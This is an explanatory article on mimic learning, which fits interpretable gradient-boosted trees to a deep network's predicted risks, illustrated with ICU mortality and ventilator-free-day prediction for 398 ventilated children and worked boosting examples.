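# Mimic learning in clinical prediction: fitting an interpretable model to a deep network's outputs

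## What mimic learning is and why it was tried in intensive care

Mimic learning is a two-step way of building a model that predicts what will happen to a patient. An analyst first trains a deep neural network on past patients' records to predict a recorded outcome, such as death or survival. The analyst then fits a more transparent model, usually a collection of small decision trees, to the network's predicted risks instead of to the recorded outcomes. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2015), in *Distilling Knowledge from Deep Networks with Applications to Healthcare Domain*, introduced the method as "interpretable mimic learning" and tried it on data from 398 children on ventilators in a Los Angeles hospital. They hoped to keep the network's accuracy in a model that a doctor could read.

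### Predicting an outcome from a patient's record

A clinical prediction model takes what staff know about a patient at some moment and returns the risk of a future event as a number between 0 and 1. Doctors have long used simpler relatives of such models. APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care, adds up points for 12 physiological measurements from the time of admission. Anyone can see how the inputs make the score, as Moss, Corsar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Demystifying the Black Box*. Newer models use machine learning. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients*, from September 2026, predicts death in hospital from the vital signs of the first 24 hours in intensive care.

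A decision tree is one kind of readable model. It is a chart of questions, such as whether the mean airway pressure on day 1 is above some threshold and, if so, whether the blood is more acidic than another threshold. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a predicted risk, so a doctor can retrace the path for any child. Single trees often predict poorly. Gradient-boosted trees add up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. They usually predict better but are harder to read.

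A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum, and bends the result with a nonlinear function $s$:

$$x^{(l+1)} = s\left(W^{(l)}x^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\right)$$

Here $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights of layer $l$ and $b^{(l)}$ its constants. The last layer outputs a predicted risk between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the weights until these risks fit the recorded outcomes. The plain network that Che and colleagues used had 109 inputs and two hidden layers, each twice as wide as the input. It therefore had roughly 72,000 adjustable numbers, and no doctor could tell from looking at them why one child's predicted risk is 0.6.

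Intensive care also produces the same measurements day after day, and a plain network receives Monday's and Thursday's values as so many separate inputs. A recurrent network instead works through the record one step at a time, applying the same weights to each day's values together with its own output from the day before. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with a running store, the cell state $c_t$, which it updates at each step $t$:

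$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

The term $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content computed from today's values and yesterday's output, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the same inputs. Old content disappears where $f_t$ is near 0 and carries forward where it is near 1, so a bad oxygen reading on day 1 can still affect the prediction after day 3.

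Researchers usually score such models by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. For example, suppose a model gave risks of 0.8 and 0.3 to two patients who died, and 0.4 and 0.1 to two who survived. Of the four possible pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, the model ranks three correctly and misranks only the pair with risks of 0.3 and 0.4, so its AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing all four by ten would leave it at 0.75, even though the risks would then be far too low.

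### Hard labels, soft labels, teacher and mimic

A patient's recorded outcome, 0 for survival or 1 for death, is a hard label, and the risk of death that a trained network predicts for that patient is a soft label. If two children both survive, they have the same hard label, 0, but the network may have predicted a risk of 0.05 for one and 0.45 for the other. The soft labels therefore show a difference in predicted risk that the hard labels do not.

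In mimic learning, the teacher is the network that supplies the soft labels, and the mimic, often called a student in the literature, is the readable model fitted to them. The obvious alternative is a directly fitted model, which is the same kind of model as the mimic but is fitted to hard labels without a teacher. The 2026 vital-signs model is a directly fitted model.

Training a mimic on a teacher's outputs may help even though the teacher was trained on the same patients. Che (2018), in *Deep learning models for temporal data in health care*, offers several reasons. The teacher may smooth over errors in the records that would mislead a simpler model, a graded risk carries more information than a 0 or a 1, and fitting to smoother targets may keep the mimic from memorising chance patterns in the data. These reasons are plausible, but they depend on the quality of the teacher's outputs. *Using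 Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes that when a teacher is too accurate and too confident, its soft labels start to look like hard ones, and the benefit of using them is lost.

### From extracted trees to mimic learning

The idea of fitting a tree to a network is about twenty years older than its use on data from the Los Angeles children. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained network. An ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because every split leaves fewer patients in each branch. TREPAN generates artificial cases and labels them with the network, so it uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. On a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly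 and the extracted tree 81.8%, compared with 71.0% for a standard tree algorithm trained directly on the hard labels.

Other researchers built small models for reasons unrelated to interpretability. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) compressed large ensembles, groups of models that predict jointly, into smaller and faster models for settings with little computing power, such as hearing aids. In 2014 Ba and Caruana trained a deep network and then trained a shallow one to imitate it. Che and colleagues built on their result that a shallow network can learn the same function as a deep one.

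Hinton, Vinyals and Dean then named the procedure distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their method is in principle close to the 2006 one, as *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) observes, but they drew attention to the information in the soft labels. A network that sorts cases into many classes gives every class a probability, and the relative sizes of even the tiny probabilities hold much of what it has learned. To make the tiny probabilities larger, Hinton and his co-authors divide the network's raw scores by a "temperature" before turning them into probabilities, which flattens the distribution. They also found it useful to keep a small term for the true labels when training the small model, because that model cannot match the soft labels exactly and it helps if its errors lean towards the right answer.

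Not all of this applies in the clinic. When there are only two outcomes, the network gives one independent probability per patient, so the mimic can learn from how the network grades risk but not from small probabilities spread across many classes. Che and colleagues also dropped the true labels from the second step, training the mimic only to minimise the mean squared difference from the soft labels. Their main departure from earlier compression work was to use gradient-boosted trees as the mimic. Earlier work had mostly replaced a large network with a small one, which is just as opaque. They reported that the trees achieved AUCs similar to or better than those of the networks.

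A second version, *Interpretable Deep Models for ICU Outcome Prediction* (2017), presented the method to a medical audience in the proceedings of the American Medical Informatics Association's 2016 symposium. The group filed a provisional patent application in December 2016, and the US patent, *Interpretable deep learning framework for mining and predictive modeling of health care*, followed in 2021.

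### Why intensive care

Intensive care produces many repeated measurements, which suit deep networks, but a wrong prediction there can do great harm. Moss and colleagues think it unlikely that a clinician would fully trust a survival prediction without understanding how the model reached it, however accurate the model. They add that accuracy may matter more than readability when a doctor weighs a prediction alongside other information, and that little research has examined which trade-offs clinicians would accept. Che and colleagues assumed that models needed to be readable. They argued that doctors already knew decision trees, but that trees overfit and handle missing values poorly, while the networks that predicted better were hard to interpret.

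### The 398 children

The data came from a clinical study with a different purpose. *Effect of tidal volume in children with acute hypoxemic respiratory failure* (Khemani, Conti and colleagues, 2009) examined whether the volume of air a ventilator delivers per breath affects how children fare. The researchers reviewed all admissions to a 20-bed unit at Children's Hospital Los Angeles between January 2000 and July 2007. They included ventilated children whose ratio of blood oxygen pressure to inhaled oxygen fraction fell below 300, a sign that the lungs transfer oxygen poorly, and excluded those with heart disease. The median age was 4.3 years, and 80 of the 398 children died.

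For each child, Che and colleagues had 27 static inputs, such as demographics, admission diagnosis and standard mortality scores, and 21 inputs (ventilator settings, blood gases and markers of lung injury) recorded daily over the first four days of ventilation. Together these make 27 + 21 × 4 = 111 numbers. Two of the first-day values are always zero, and dropping them leaves 109.

The researchers filled in the 13.43% of values that were missing, using the most common value for yes-or-no inputs and the average for the rest. In the tables of Khemani and colleagues, the number of children with measurements falls from 398 at the start to 376, 343 and 290 over the next three days, presumably because the others had come off the ventilator or died. Of the 108 children without day-3 values, 28 died (26%), compared with 52 of the 290 who had them (18%). A missing day-3 value is therefore a clue to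 the outcome, but filling it with an average makes a child who was not measured look like a typical child who was.

The dataset is also small, and 80 deaths are very few for fitting 72,000 weights. *Contributions of Artificial Intelligence to Decision Making in Nursing*, a scoping review, describes a deep model of intensive-care mortality trained on 198,167 patients. In the 2009 study, the oxygen ratio taken at the start predicted death on its own with an AUC of 0.693, which is a useful minimum for comparison.

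The researchers set two prediction tasks. In the mortality task, the hard label is 1 if the child died within 60 days of admission. Khemani and colleagues instead counted deaths in intensive care, and also found 80. The record shows clearly whether a child died, but the deaths happened for different reasons. Only 29 of the 80 children died of respiratory failure that treatment could not reverse, and 34 had a documented limit on their care or an order not to resuscitate. A model trained on this label therefore partly predicts decisions made by families and doctors.

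The other task concerns ventilator-free days, the number of days out of 28 on which a child is alive and off the ventilator. More is better, and by the usual convention a child who dies scores zero. The 2015 paper contradicts itself on this task. It gives 235 children a positive label and describes them as "patients who survive and stay long enough on ventilators", though a long stay on a ventilator is a bad outcome. It also calls 14 or fewer ventilator-free days bad and more than 14 good.

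Che reports that 59.05% of the patients, or 235 of 398, had more than 14 ventilator-free days, so the positives are the children who did well. If the label had meant survivors with a long stay on the ventilator, there could have been at most 83 positives, since 318 children survived and 235 of those had more than 14 ventilator-free days. The slip doesn't affect the AUC, but it matters to anyone reading an explanation, because an input that raises the prediction is a bad sign in the mortality task and a good sign in this one.

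### Replacing the network or explaining it

A hospital could use a finished mimic in two different ways, and much of the confusion about the method comes from failing to distinguish them.

The mimic could replace the teacher network, which would then be needed only during development, to produce soft labels. The mimic would make the predictions at the bedside. Che and colleagues use the mimic this way when they apply it directly to the original task. In the patent, too, a new patient's measurements go into the mimic, and the clinician considers its prediction when planning treatment.

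The hospital could instead keep the network in service and use the mimic to explain it. Craven and Shavlik intended their tree for this purpose, as a description of the network. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) has the same aim. In its approach, a data scientist inspects an extracted tree to find faults in a more complex model, such as one that predicts diabetes risk.

Whether a mimic is good depends on whether the hospital wants it to replace the teacher or to explain it. In the earlier example of four patients, if the teacher is the model with the AUC of 0.75, a mimic might give the two patients who died risks of 0.7 and 0.5, and the two who survived 0.4 and 0.1. This mimic ranks both patients who died above both who survived, so its AUC is 1 and it would improve on the teacher as a replacement. But the teacher ranked a patient who died below one who survived,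 and nobody could discover that mistake by studying the mimic, so it fails as an explanation where one would be most useful.

A mimic model used to explain its teacher needs fidelity, meaning that its outputs must be close to the teacher's, whatever the true outcomes. In the heart-disease test, Craven and Shavlik found that the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of patients. That is high, but for the other 6% or so, the tree gives reasons for a classification that the network did not make. If the mimic replaces the network, such disagreements matter only if they make the predictions worse, because the trees a doctor reads are the ones that produced the risk estimate.

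Che presents mimic learning as a response to the difficulty of interpreting deep models, and also uses the mimic as the predictor. The 2015 paper measured performance by AUC against the recorded outcomes. This is evidence of how well the mimic can replace the network, but it doesn't establish how well the mimic describes the network.

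## Producing the network's predictions for the mimic to learn from

To fit a mimic, an analyst needs a table with one row per patient, containing the patient's inputs and the teacher's predicted risk. The trees learn only from this table, so a mistake in the inputs or the predicted risks carries over into the mimic.

### Flattening the record

Decision trees take a fixed list of inputs, but an intensive-care record is a grid of variables by days. Suppose that staff record $P$ variables at each of $T$ time steps, along with $Q$ static values such as sex or admission diagnosis. Che and colleagues flatten the grid by writing the time steps one after another and joining the static values to them:

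$$x = (x_{1,1},\ldots,x_{1,P},\;\ldots,\;x_{T,1},\ldots,x_{T,P},\;s_1,\ldots,s_Q)$$

The resulting vector has $TP + Q$ entries, or 111 for the Los Angeles children.

Flattening keeps every number but discards the order of the days. A tree treats mean airway pressure on day 1 and on day 2 as unrelated columns, so shuffling the columns would not change what it can learn. A recurrent network applies the same weights each day, so what it learns about a rise in pressure early in the stay also applies later. A tree that splits on one column at a time has to approximate "higher than yesterday" with a series of thresholds, and it needs another series for the next pair of days. With only 80 deaths, it soon has too few patients left for such splits. Analysts can help by supplying differences as separate inputs, such as the change in the oxygen ratio, which is one of the daily inputs in Che's tables.

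Flattening also requires every patient to have the same number of days. A child who came off the ventilator after two days still gets four days of columns, with averages in the empty ones. Che concedes that this may not be the best way to fill gaps. Another chapter of the same dissertation develops a recurrent network that also receives a marker of whether staff took each measurement and the time since the last one. Trees could use such markers too, with a 0-or-1 column for each of the 84 daily values. This would bring the Los Angeles table to 195 columns, which is a lot for 398 children, but it would preserve the information about which values were missing.

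The teacher and the mimic can receive different inputs. Che gave the recurrent network only the daily measurements, and used a combined network to include the static values. If a mimic of the purely recurrent network receives all 109 inputs and splits on admission diagnosis, the diagnosis must be a proxy for something in the daily values, because the teacher never received it.

### Two pipelines from network to soft label

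In the basic procedure, called the direct pipeline, the analyst trains the network on the hard labels, uses its predicted risk for each training patient as that patient's soft label, and fits the trees to the soft labels.

The other pipeline adds a helper model. The analyst trains the network in the same way, but instead of the predicted risk, records the activations of its top hidden layer, which are the numbers this layer passes to the output. A logistic regression then learns to predict the hard label from these activations, and its predicted risk becomes the soft label. The trees still receive the original inputs, since a doctor couldn't interpret a rule about hidden activations. The 2015 paper calls the helper version Pipeline 1, while Che's dissertation uses that name for the direct version.

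For a plain network, the two pipelines differ less than they seem to. If $h$ is the vector of top-layer activations, the network's own last layer already computes

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

which is a logistic regression on $h$. The helper merely estimates $w$ and $b$ again with $h$ held fixed. In the plain network from 2015, $h$ has 218 entries, so the helper has 219 numbers to fit. When a fifth of the children are set aside for testing, about 318 remain, 64 of whom died. Without a penalty on large weights, a model with that much freedom can come close to reproducing the outcomes of the children it was fitted to. With a recurrent network the change is larger, because the helper receives the outputs from every time step.

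Che reports that the direct pipeline gave slightly better mimics, with AUCs of 0.790 against 0.767 for mortality and 0.789 against 0.780 for ventilator-free days. The 95% interval for the mortality AUC of 0.790 is ±0.03, so these results are only weak evidence of a difference between the two pipelines. The direct pipeline's simplicity is enough reason to try it first.

### Why soft labels can help

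Suppose a child's true risk of death is $p = 0.2$, so one in five children with the same inputs would die. The child's hard label is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. Its mean equals the true risk, but its variance is $p(1-p) = 0.16$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.4.

A tree leaf averages the labels of the patients who reach it. If $n$ children, each with a true risk of 20%, reach a leaf, the variance of their average hard label is $0.16/n$. With 20 children the standard deviation is 0.09, so the leaf's estimate could easily be 11% or 29%. A perfect teacher would give every child a soft label of 0.2, and the leaf's estimate would be right even with one child.

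Real teachers also make errors. Suppose the teacher predicts 0.25 for all these children, whose true risk is 0.2. The leaf's squared error is then $0.05^2 = 0.0025$, however many children it holds. Hard labels have the same expected squared error when $0.16/n = 0.0025$, or $n = 64$, so the biased teacher gives the better estimate only in leaves with fewer than 64 children. Soft labels are therefore likely to help most when data are scarce, but that is also when a good teacher is hardest to train.

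Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, give the general argument. They compare ordinary training on hard labels with training in which each case counts under every possible outcome, weighted by the true probabilities. With two outcomes, squared error and a mimic that predicts $f$, the weighted loss is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $f$, so fitting trees to soft labels by squared error, as Che and colleagues do, is equivalent to minimising this weighted loss with the teacher's risk in place of $p$.

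Both kinds of training aim at the same target on average, but one is noisier. If $\ell$ is the loss on a random patient with inputs $x$, its variance under hard labels has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[\ell \mid x]\big) + E\big(\mathrm{Var}[\ell \mid x]\big)$$

The first part comes from which patients are in the sample. The second comes from chance in which patients die among those with the same inputs, and training on true probabilities removes it entirely. Training on them has no advantage if the inputs fully determine the outcome. In a simulation with known probabilities, Menon and colleagues trained a linear model on 5 to 500 cases, and true probabilities had the greatest advantage over hard labels in the small samples.

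For an imperfect teacher, they bound the gap between the loss that the student minimises on $N$ training cases, $\tilde R$, and the loss it would have across the whole population, $R$:

$$E\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\ell) + O\Big(\big(E\|p_t - p^*\|\big)^2\Big)$$

Here $\tilde\ell$ is the loss on one case under the teacher's probabilities $p_t$, and $p^*$ are the true ones. Adding patients shrinks the first term but not the second, just as a larger leaf does not correct a teacher that is off by 0.05. Menon and colleagues warn that the bound may be loose. *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026) notes that such analyses describe a student that has fully minimised its training loss. Boosted trees, however, usually stop training before that point.

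The bound does have a practical use, because it makes a teacher's quality depend on its probabilities. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) observes that improving a teacher's accuracy and improving its probability estimates are different tasks. Menon and colleagues demonstrated this by distorting true probabilities without changing any classification. The teachers were equally accurate, but the student did best with the undistorted one. In another simulation, they trained decision-tree teachers of depth 4 to 8 on 5,000 cases and used each to train a tree of depth 4. The best student came from the teacher of depth 6, whose probabilities had the smallest squared error.

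An analyst choosing between teachers should compare their log-loss or squared error on held-out patients, not only their AUC. AUC can be high even when every predicted risk is too low, and the mimic would learn those errors. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty in their weights, as teachers because their outputs are better calibrated.

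### The trap of labelling the training patients

Menon's bound assumes that the teacher and the student learn from separate samples. In mimic learning they usually learn from the same patients, and a flexible network predicts the outcomes of its own training patients too confidently because it has partly memorised which of them died.

A simple model shows what this does to the labels. Let $m$ be the degree of memorisation, and suppose that the teacher gives a patient with true risk $p$ and outcome $y$ the label $(1-m)p + my$. Its variance is $m^2p(1-p)$. For children with a true risk of 0.2:

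| Memorisation $m$ | Label if the child survived | Label if the child died | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.16 |

At $m = 0.9$ the labels still look soft, but they contain most of the noise they were meant to remove. A good AUC on new patients does not rule this out, because a network can predict well for them and still reproduce the outcomes of the patients it trained on. Dao, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference*, prove that in the worst case the student's error never falls below a fixed level, however many cases it learns from, even if the teacher generalises well. In their tests on a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, with a 500-tree forest as the teacher, labelling each case with a teacher that had not trained on it raised the student's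 AUC by up to 4 percentage points.

The 2015 paper by Che and colleagues describes no safeguard of this kind. Che's later account lists early stopping, weight penalties and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. These limit memorisation, but the soft labels still come from a network that trained on the same children. Che remarks that a soft label is usually "close but not exactly the same as" the hard one. For a child who died, such a close match is a warning sign of memorisation, because the best network had an AUC of 0.78 on new patients and should seldom be nearly certain that a particular child will die.

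### Out-of-fold labels

The remedy is to label each patient with a teacher that did not train on that patient. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Tabular Foundation Models for Structured Health Data*, apply it to 19 health datasets. Their teachers are large networks, trained in advance on many other tables, that predict a patient's outcome after taking in the hospital's own patients and outcomes as context. Without a safeguard, the outcome to be predicted would sit in the teacher's input. With test patients already set aside, their procedure is as follows:

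1. Divide the training patients into five folds of equal size, each with about the same share of deaths.
2. Leave out the first fold and give the teacher the patients and outcomes of the other four.
3. Use this teacher to predict a risk for every patient in the fold left out, and for nobody else.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other folds, starting with a fresh teacher every time.
5. Put the five sets of predictions together, so that each patient has one out-of-fold label.
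6. Fit the mimic to all the training patients, with these labels as targets.

The same steps work with an ordinary network, which the analyst trains from scratch in step 2. The analyst must then exclude the held-out fold from everything that shapes the teacher, including the averages used to fill in missing values and the decision about when to stop training.

Tanna and colleagues call out-of-fold prediction "a correctness requirement rather than a tunable hyperparameter". The number of folds matters much less, since using three or ten instead of five changed AUC by less than 0.005. The teacher required 0.6 and 2 times as much computation, respectively. Their tree mimics kept nearly all of the teachers' AUC, although a neural-network mimic did better when trained on hard labels alone.

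In a small dataset, this procedure leaves each teacher with little data to train on. Of the 318 Los Angeles children left after setting aside a test fold, each teacher would train on about 254, with 51 deaths among them. Its labels would be less overconfident than those of a teacher trained on all 318, but it would be a somewhat worse model. The analyst could also compare the out-of-fold labels with the recorded outcomes to see whether the teacher's predicted risks are too high or too low.

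Out-of-fold labels suit a mimic that will replace the network. They are less suitable for a mimic meant to explain the network a hospital already uses, because they come from five other networks. In that case, the hospital should label patients with the network it uses, preferably patients who were not in that network's training data.

### Log-odds, temperature and true outcomes

Che and colleagues fit their trees to probabilities, while Tanna and colleagues fit theirs to log-odds. This choice determines which differences between patients most affect the fit. Risks of 0.01 and 0.001 differ by only 0.009 as probabilities but by 2.3 as log-odds. Risks of 0.5 and 0.2 differ by 0.3 as probabilities and by 1.4 as log-odds. A mimic fitted to log-odds may therefore use many of its splits to separate patients at very low risk from those at even lower risk.

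Any prediction in log-odds converts back to a risk between 0 and 1, whereas a sum of trees fitted to probabilities can fall outside that range. But averaging log-odds distorts the risk. If a leaf holds two patients with risks of 0.01 and 0.5, their average risk is 0.255, while their average log-odds convert back to a risk of 0.09. If doctors will act on the risk itself, probabilities are the safer target.

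Hinton and his co-authors introduced temperature to bring out tiny probabilities, but when there are only two outcomes, it can be used to correct an overconfident teacher. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 2 turns a risk of 0.2 into 0.33 and a risk of 0.9 into 0.75. This improves the labels if the teacher was overconfident but makes them worse if its predictions were already accurate. Menon and colleagues treat temperature as a correction of this kind. In an image-recognition test, a temperature of 2 gave the most accurate teacher probabilities and 3 gave the most accurate student. Tanna and colleagues vary the temperature by patient, from 1 where the teacher's prediction is confident to 5 where it is uncertain. For clinical risks, a single temperature that makes the out-of-fold labels agree with the recorded outcomes is easier to justify.

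The analyst can also train the mimic on a mix of soft labels and recorded outcomes. With squared error, weighting the soft labels $s$ by 0.7 and the recorded outcomes $y$ by 0.3 is the same as fitting to the target $0.7s + 0.3y$. This cuts the teacher's bias by 30%, but it reintroduces as much noise as memorisation of $m = 0.3$ would. Dao and colleagues propose a more refined correction for teachers that are too simple. They fit the student to $\log \hat p + \gamma(y - \hat p)$, where $\hat p$ is the teacher's probability. In theory, $\gamma = 1/\hat p$ removes most of the bias, but for a patient with a predicted risk of 0.02 who then dies, it adds 49 to a target of about −4. They therefore use smaller values of $\gamma$, which leave some bias but greatly reduce the variance.

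### Patients without recorded outcomes

A teacher can label any patient whose inputs are known, even if nobody recorded the outcome. Such patients enlarge the mimic's training set, and the teacher's predictions for them cannot be memorised outcomes. Menon and colleagues note that their assumption of separate samples holds when a teacher labels a large unlabelled pool. A hospital that followed up only some of its ventilated children could have the teacher label the others, as long as they resemble the patients the mimic will be used for.

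When there are too few real patients, the analyst can generate artificial ones, as Craven and Shavlik did for their tree. Dao and colleagues report that synthetic cases have often improved student models in earlier work, but they do not settle when those cases compensate for an overfitted teacher model.

Some of these patients may have combinations of values that no real patient could have. The Los Angeles data include the oxygen pressure in the blood, the fraction of oxygen in the inhaled air, and the ratio of the two. A patient with a pressure of 100 and a fraction of 0.5 must have a ratio of 200, but a program that draws each value separately might produce a ratio of 80. The network will still return a risk for this patient, but nothing in its training constrains that risk, and the mimic may use up splits reproducing it.

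Analysts can reduce the problem by calculating derived values instead of sampling them, or by generating whole records with a model trained on real ones. Che built such a generator for a different purpose, to improve predictions when few patients have labels. Che also compared how often pairs of diagnoses occurred together in real and artificial records, which can expose faults that checking one variable at a time would miss.

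### A language model as the teacher

The teacher does not have to be trained on hospital outcomes. In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used three language models from 2023 and 2024 as teachers: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wanted to measure which links between risk factors and disease the models had learned from their training text.

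For their main experiment, they chose 20 established risk factors for cardiovascular disease and gave each its own probability distribution, wide enough to include abnormal values. They drew 20,000 artificial patients from these distributions, described each patient in sentences, and asked each language model ten times for the patient's ten-year risk. As the mimic, they fitted a separate linear regression to each model's 200,000 answers.

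Han and colleagues avoided real records for two reasons. If a dataset had been part of a language model's training text, the model might recall the outcomes instead of predicting them. Sending patients' records to a commercial model also raises privacy concerns.

They then applied the mimics to 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. The mimic of GPT-4 had a concordance index (a version of AUC for events over time) of 0.736, which was 0.010 higher than that of a standard American risk calculator. The mimics' predicted risks were less accurate than their ranking of participants by risk. The predicted risks averaged 13.7% for the mimic of GPT-4, 11.8% for Claude's and 7.9% for Gemini's, but 6.4% of participants had a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

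Querying the model ten times per patient does little to reduce errors of this sort. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) shows that, in linear regression, averaging $k$ outputs per case reduces the random noise in the labels in proportion to $1/k$. Averaging cannot correct a model that consistently overestimates risk. Ten outputs for one patient also provide less information than one output for each of ten patients, so a regression that treats all 200,000 outputs as independent will give confidence intervals that are too narrow.

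Drawing each risk factor separately can also produce impossible patients, such as one without diabetes whose long-term blood sugar is far into the diabetic range. But it helps when explaining the teacher, because the risk factors in the constructed patients are unrelated. In real patients they occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

In a second experiment, Han and colleagues asked the language models to estimate kidney function from age, sex, race and creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A 2009 equation raised the estimate for Black patients by 15.9%, an adjustment that medical experts have since rejected. For Black patients with the same age, sex and creatinine as white patients, GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher, Claude's 22.7% higher and Gemini's 0.8% higher. Overestimating kidney function can delay the diagnosis of kidney disease.

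## Fitting gradient-boosted trees to the predictions

Once every training patient has a soft label, the analyst can fit the mimic. Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time and never changes earlier ones. Friedman (2001) set out the general method in *Greedy Function Approximation*. Che and colleagues use the version for squared error, which *Gradient tree boosting from scratch* implements in about ten lines of code.

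### The algorithm

Let $s_i$ be the soft label of patient $i$, $x_i$ the patient's inputs, and $F_m$ the mimic after $m$ trees.

1. Start with the same prediction for everyone, the mean soft label: $F_0 = \bar s$.
2. Compute each patient's residual, $r_i = s_i - F_{m-1}(x_i)$, which is the error that remains.
3. Fit a small regression tree $h_m$ to the residuals. Each leaf holds the average residual of the patients who reach it.
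4. Multiply the tree by a learning rate $\nu$ between 0 and 1, and add it to the mimic: $F_m = F_{m-1} + \nu h_m$.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop at a set number of trees or when the error on held-out patients no longer falls.

To grow the tree in step 3, the program tries every threshold on every input and computes how much each split would reduce the squared error:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{n_L n_R}{n_L + n_R}\,(\bar r_L - \bar r_R)^2$$

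Here $n_L$ and $n_R$ are the numbers of patients on the two sides, and $\bar r_L$ and $\bar r_R$ are their average residuals. The program makes the split with the largest gain, then repeats the search within each side until the tree reaches its maximum depth.

The whole procedure tries to minimise the sum of squared differences from the soft labels:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(s_i - F(x_i)\big)^2$$

The word "gradient" comes from how the loss changes as a prediction moves. For one patient, halve the squared error to keep the algebra tidy, and differentiate with respect to the prediction:

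$$L = \tfrac12 (s - F)^2, \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial F} = s - F$$

The negative gradient is the residual, so moving each training patient's prediction slightly in the direction of its residual reduces the error fastest. But these corrections are defined only for the training patients, and the mimic must also make predictions for newly admitted children. Friedman explains that fitting a tree to the residuals solves this problem, because a tree gives a correction for any set of inputs. For a different loss, the analyst replaces the residual in step 2 with that loss's negative gradient and leaves most of the procedure unchanged.

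### Six patients by hand

Suppose six patients, ordered by a single input such as mean airway pressure, have soft labels of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.7, and each tree can split only once. The mean label is 0.4, so the first residuals are −0.3, −0.3, −0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3.

Splitting between the third and fourth patients gives the largest gain, 0.427. The next best splits, after the second patient or after the fourth, have gains of 0.27. The first tree therefore divides the patients into two groups of three, with average residuals of −0.267 and +0.267. At a learning rate of 0.1, the predictions become 0.4 − 0.027 = 0.373 for the lower group and 0.4 + 0.027 = 0.427 for the upper group.

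In the second round, the residuals are −0.273, −0.273 and −0.173 in the lower group, and 0.173, 0.273 and 0.273 in the upper. They average −0.24 and +0.24. The second tree splits at the same place and moves the predictions by a tenth of these averages, to 0.349 and 0.451.

Each round removes a tenth of what remains. As long as the trees keep splitting at this place, the distance between a group's prediction and its average label after $m$ rounds is $0.267 \times 0.9^m$:

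| Trees | Lower group | Upper group | Distance still to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.427 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.349 | 0.451 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.226 | 0.574 | 0.093 |
| 50 | 0.135 | 0.665 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.133 | 0.667 | 0.000007 |

The last two rows are a simplification. After 12 trees, the average residuals have shrunk to 0.075, and splitting off the first two patients or the last two reduces the error more than the middle split does. From the thirteenth tree on, the program also uses these splits, which raise the third patient's prediction from the group average of 0.133 towards the correct label of 0.2.

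Trees of depth 3 would separate all four distinct labels in the first round. Every residual would then shrink by a tenth per round, and after 100 rounds the mimic would match all six labels to within 0.00001. It would match them just as closely if the network had memorised the patients' outcomes, so a close fit to the training labels is not evidence that the mimic is good.

### The founding settings

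Che and colleagues allowed at most 100 trees of depth 3, with a learning rate of 0.1. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, so the mimic has up to 800 leaves and 700 splits. They say this depth is enough for boosting, but they describe no search for better values.

The settings are the defaults of scikit-learn, the software library used in the 2015 paper. They are listed in scikit-learn's *sklearn.ensemble.GradientBoostingRegressor*, a manual page that predates the paper, and in the current page, scikit-learn's *GradientBoostingRegressor*. They are reasonable starting values, but they were not chosen for a dataset of 398 ventilated children.

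The current defaults allow a leaf to hold a single patient, which matters in small datasets because such a leaf reproduces any error the network made for that child. The short program in *Gradient tree boosting from scratch* requires at least ten patients per leaf and fits each tree to a random half of the data, so one odd label has less influence on the mimic.

The learning rate and the number of trees have to suit each other. Friedman demonstrated this with 5,000 artificial cases whose targets contained random noise, using trees with 11 leaves. The error here is a fraction of the error that the best constant prediction would make:

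| Learning rate | Trees at the lowest error | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 0.34 |
| 0.125 | 146 | 0.32 |
| 0.06 | 326 | 0.32 |
| 0.03 | 855 | 0.32 |

Lowering the learning rate improved predictions down to a rate of about 0.125, and below that it only made the model larger. Friedman could not fully explain why low rates help so much. The experiment supports using as many trees as computing time allows and then adjusting the learning rate to suit that number.

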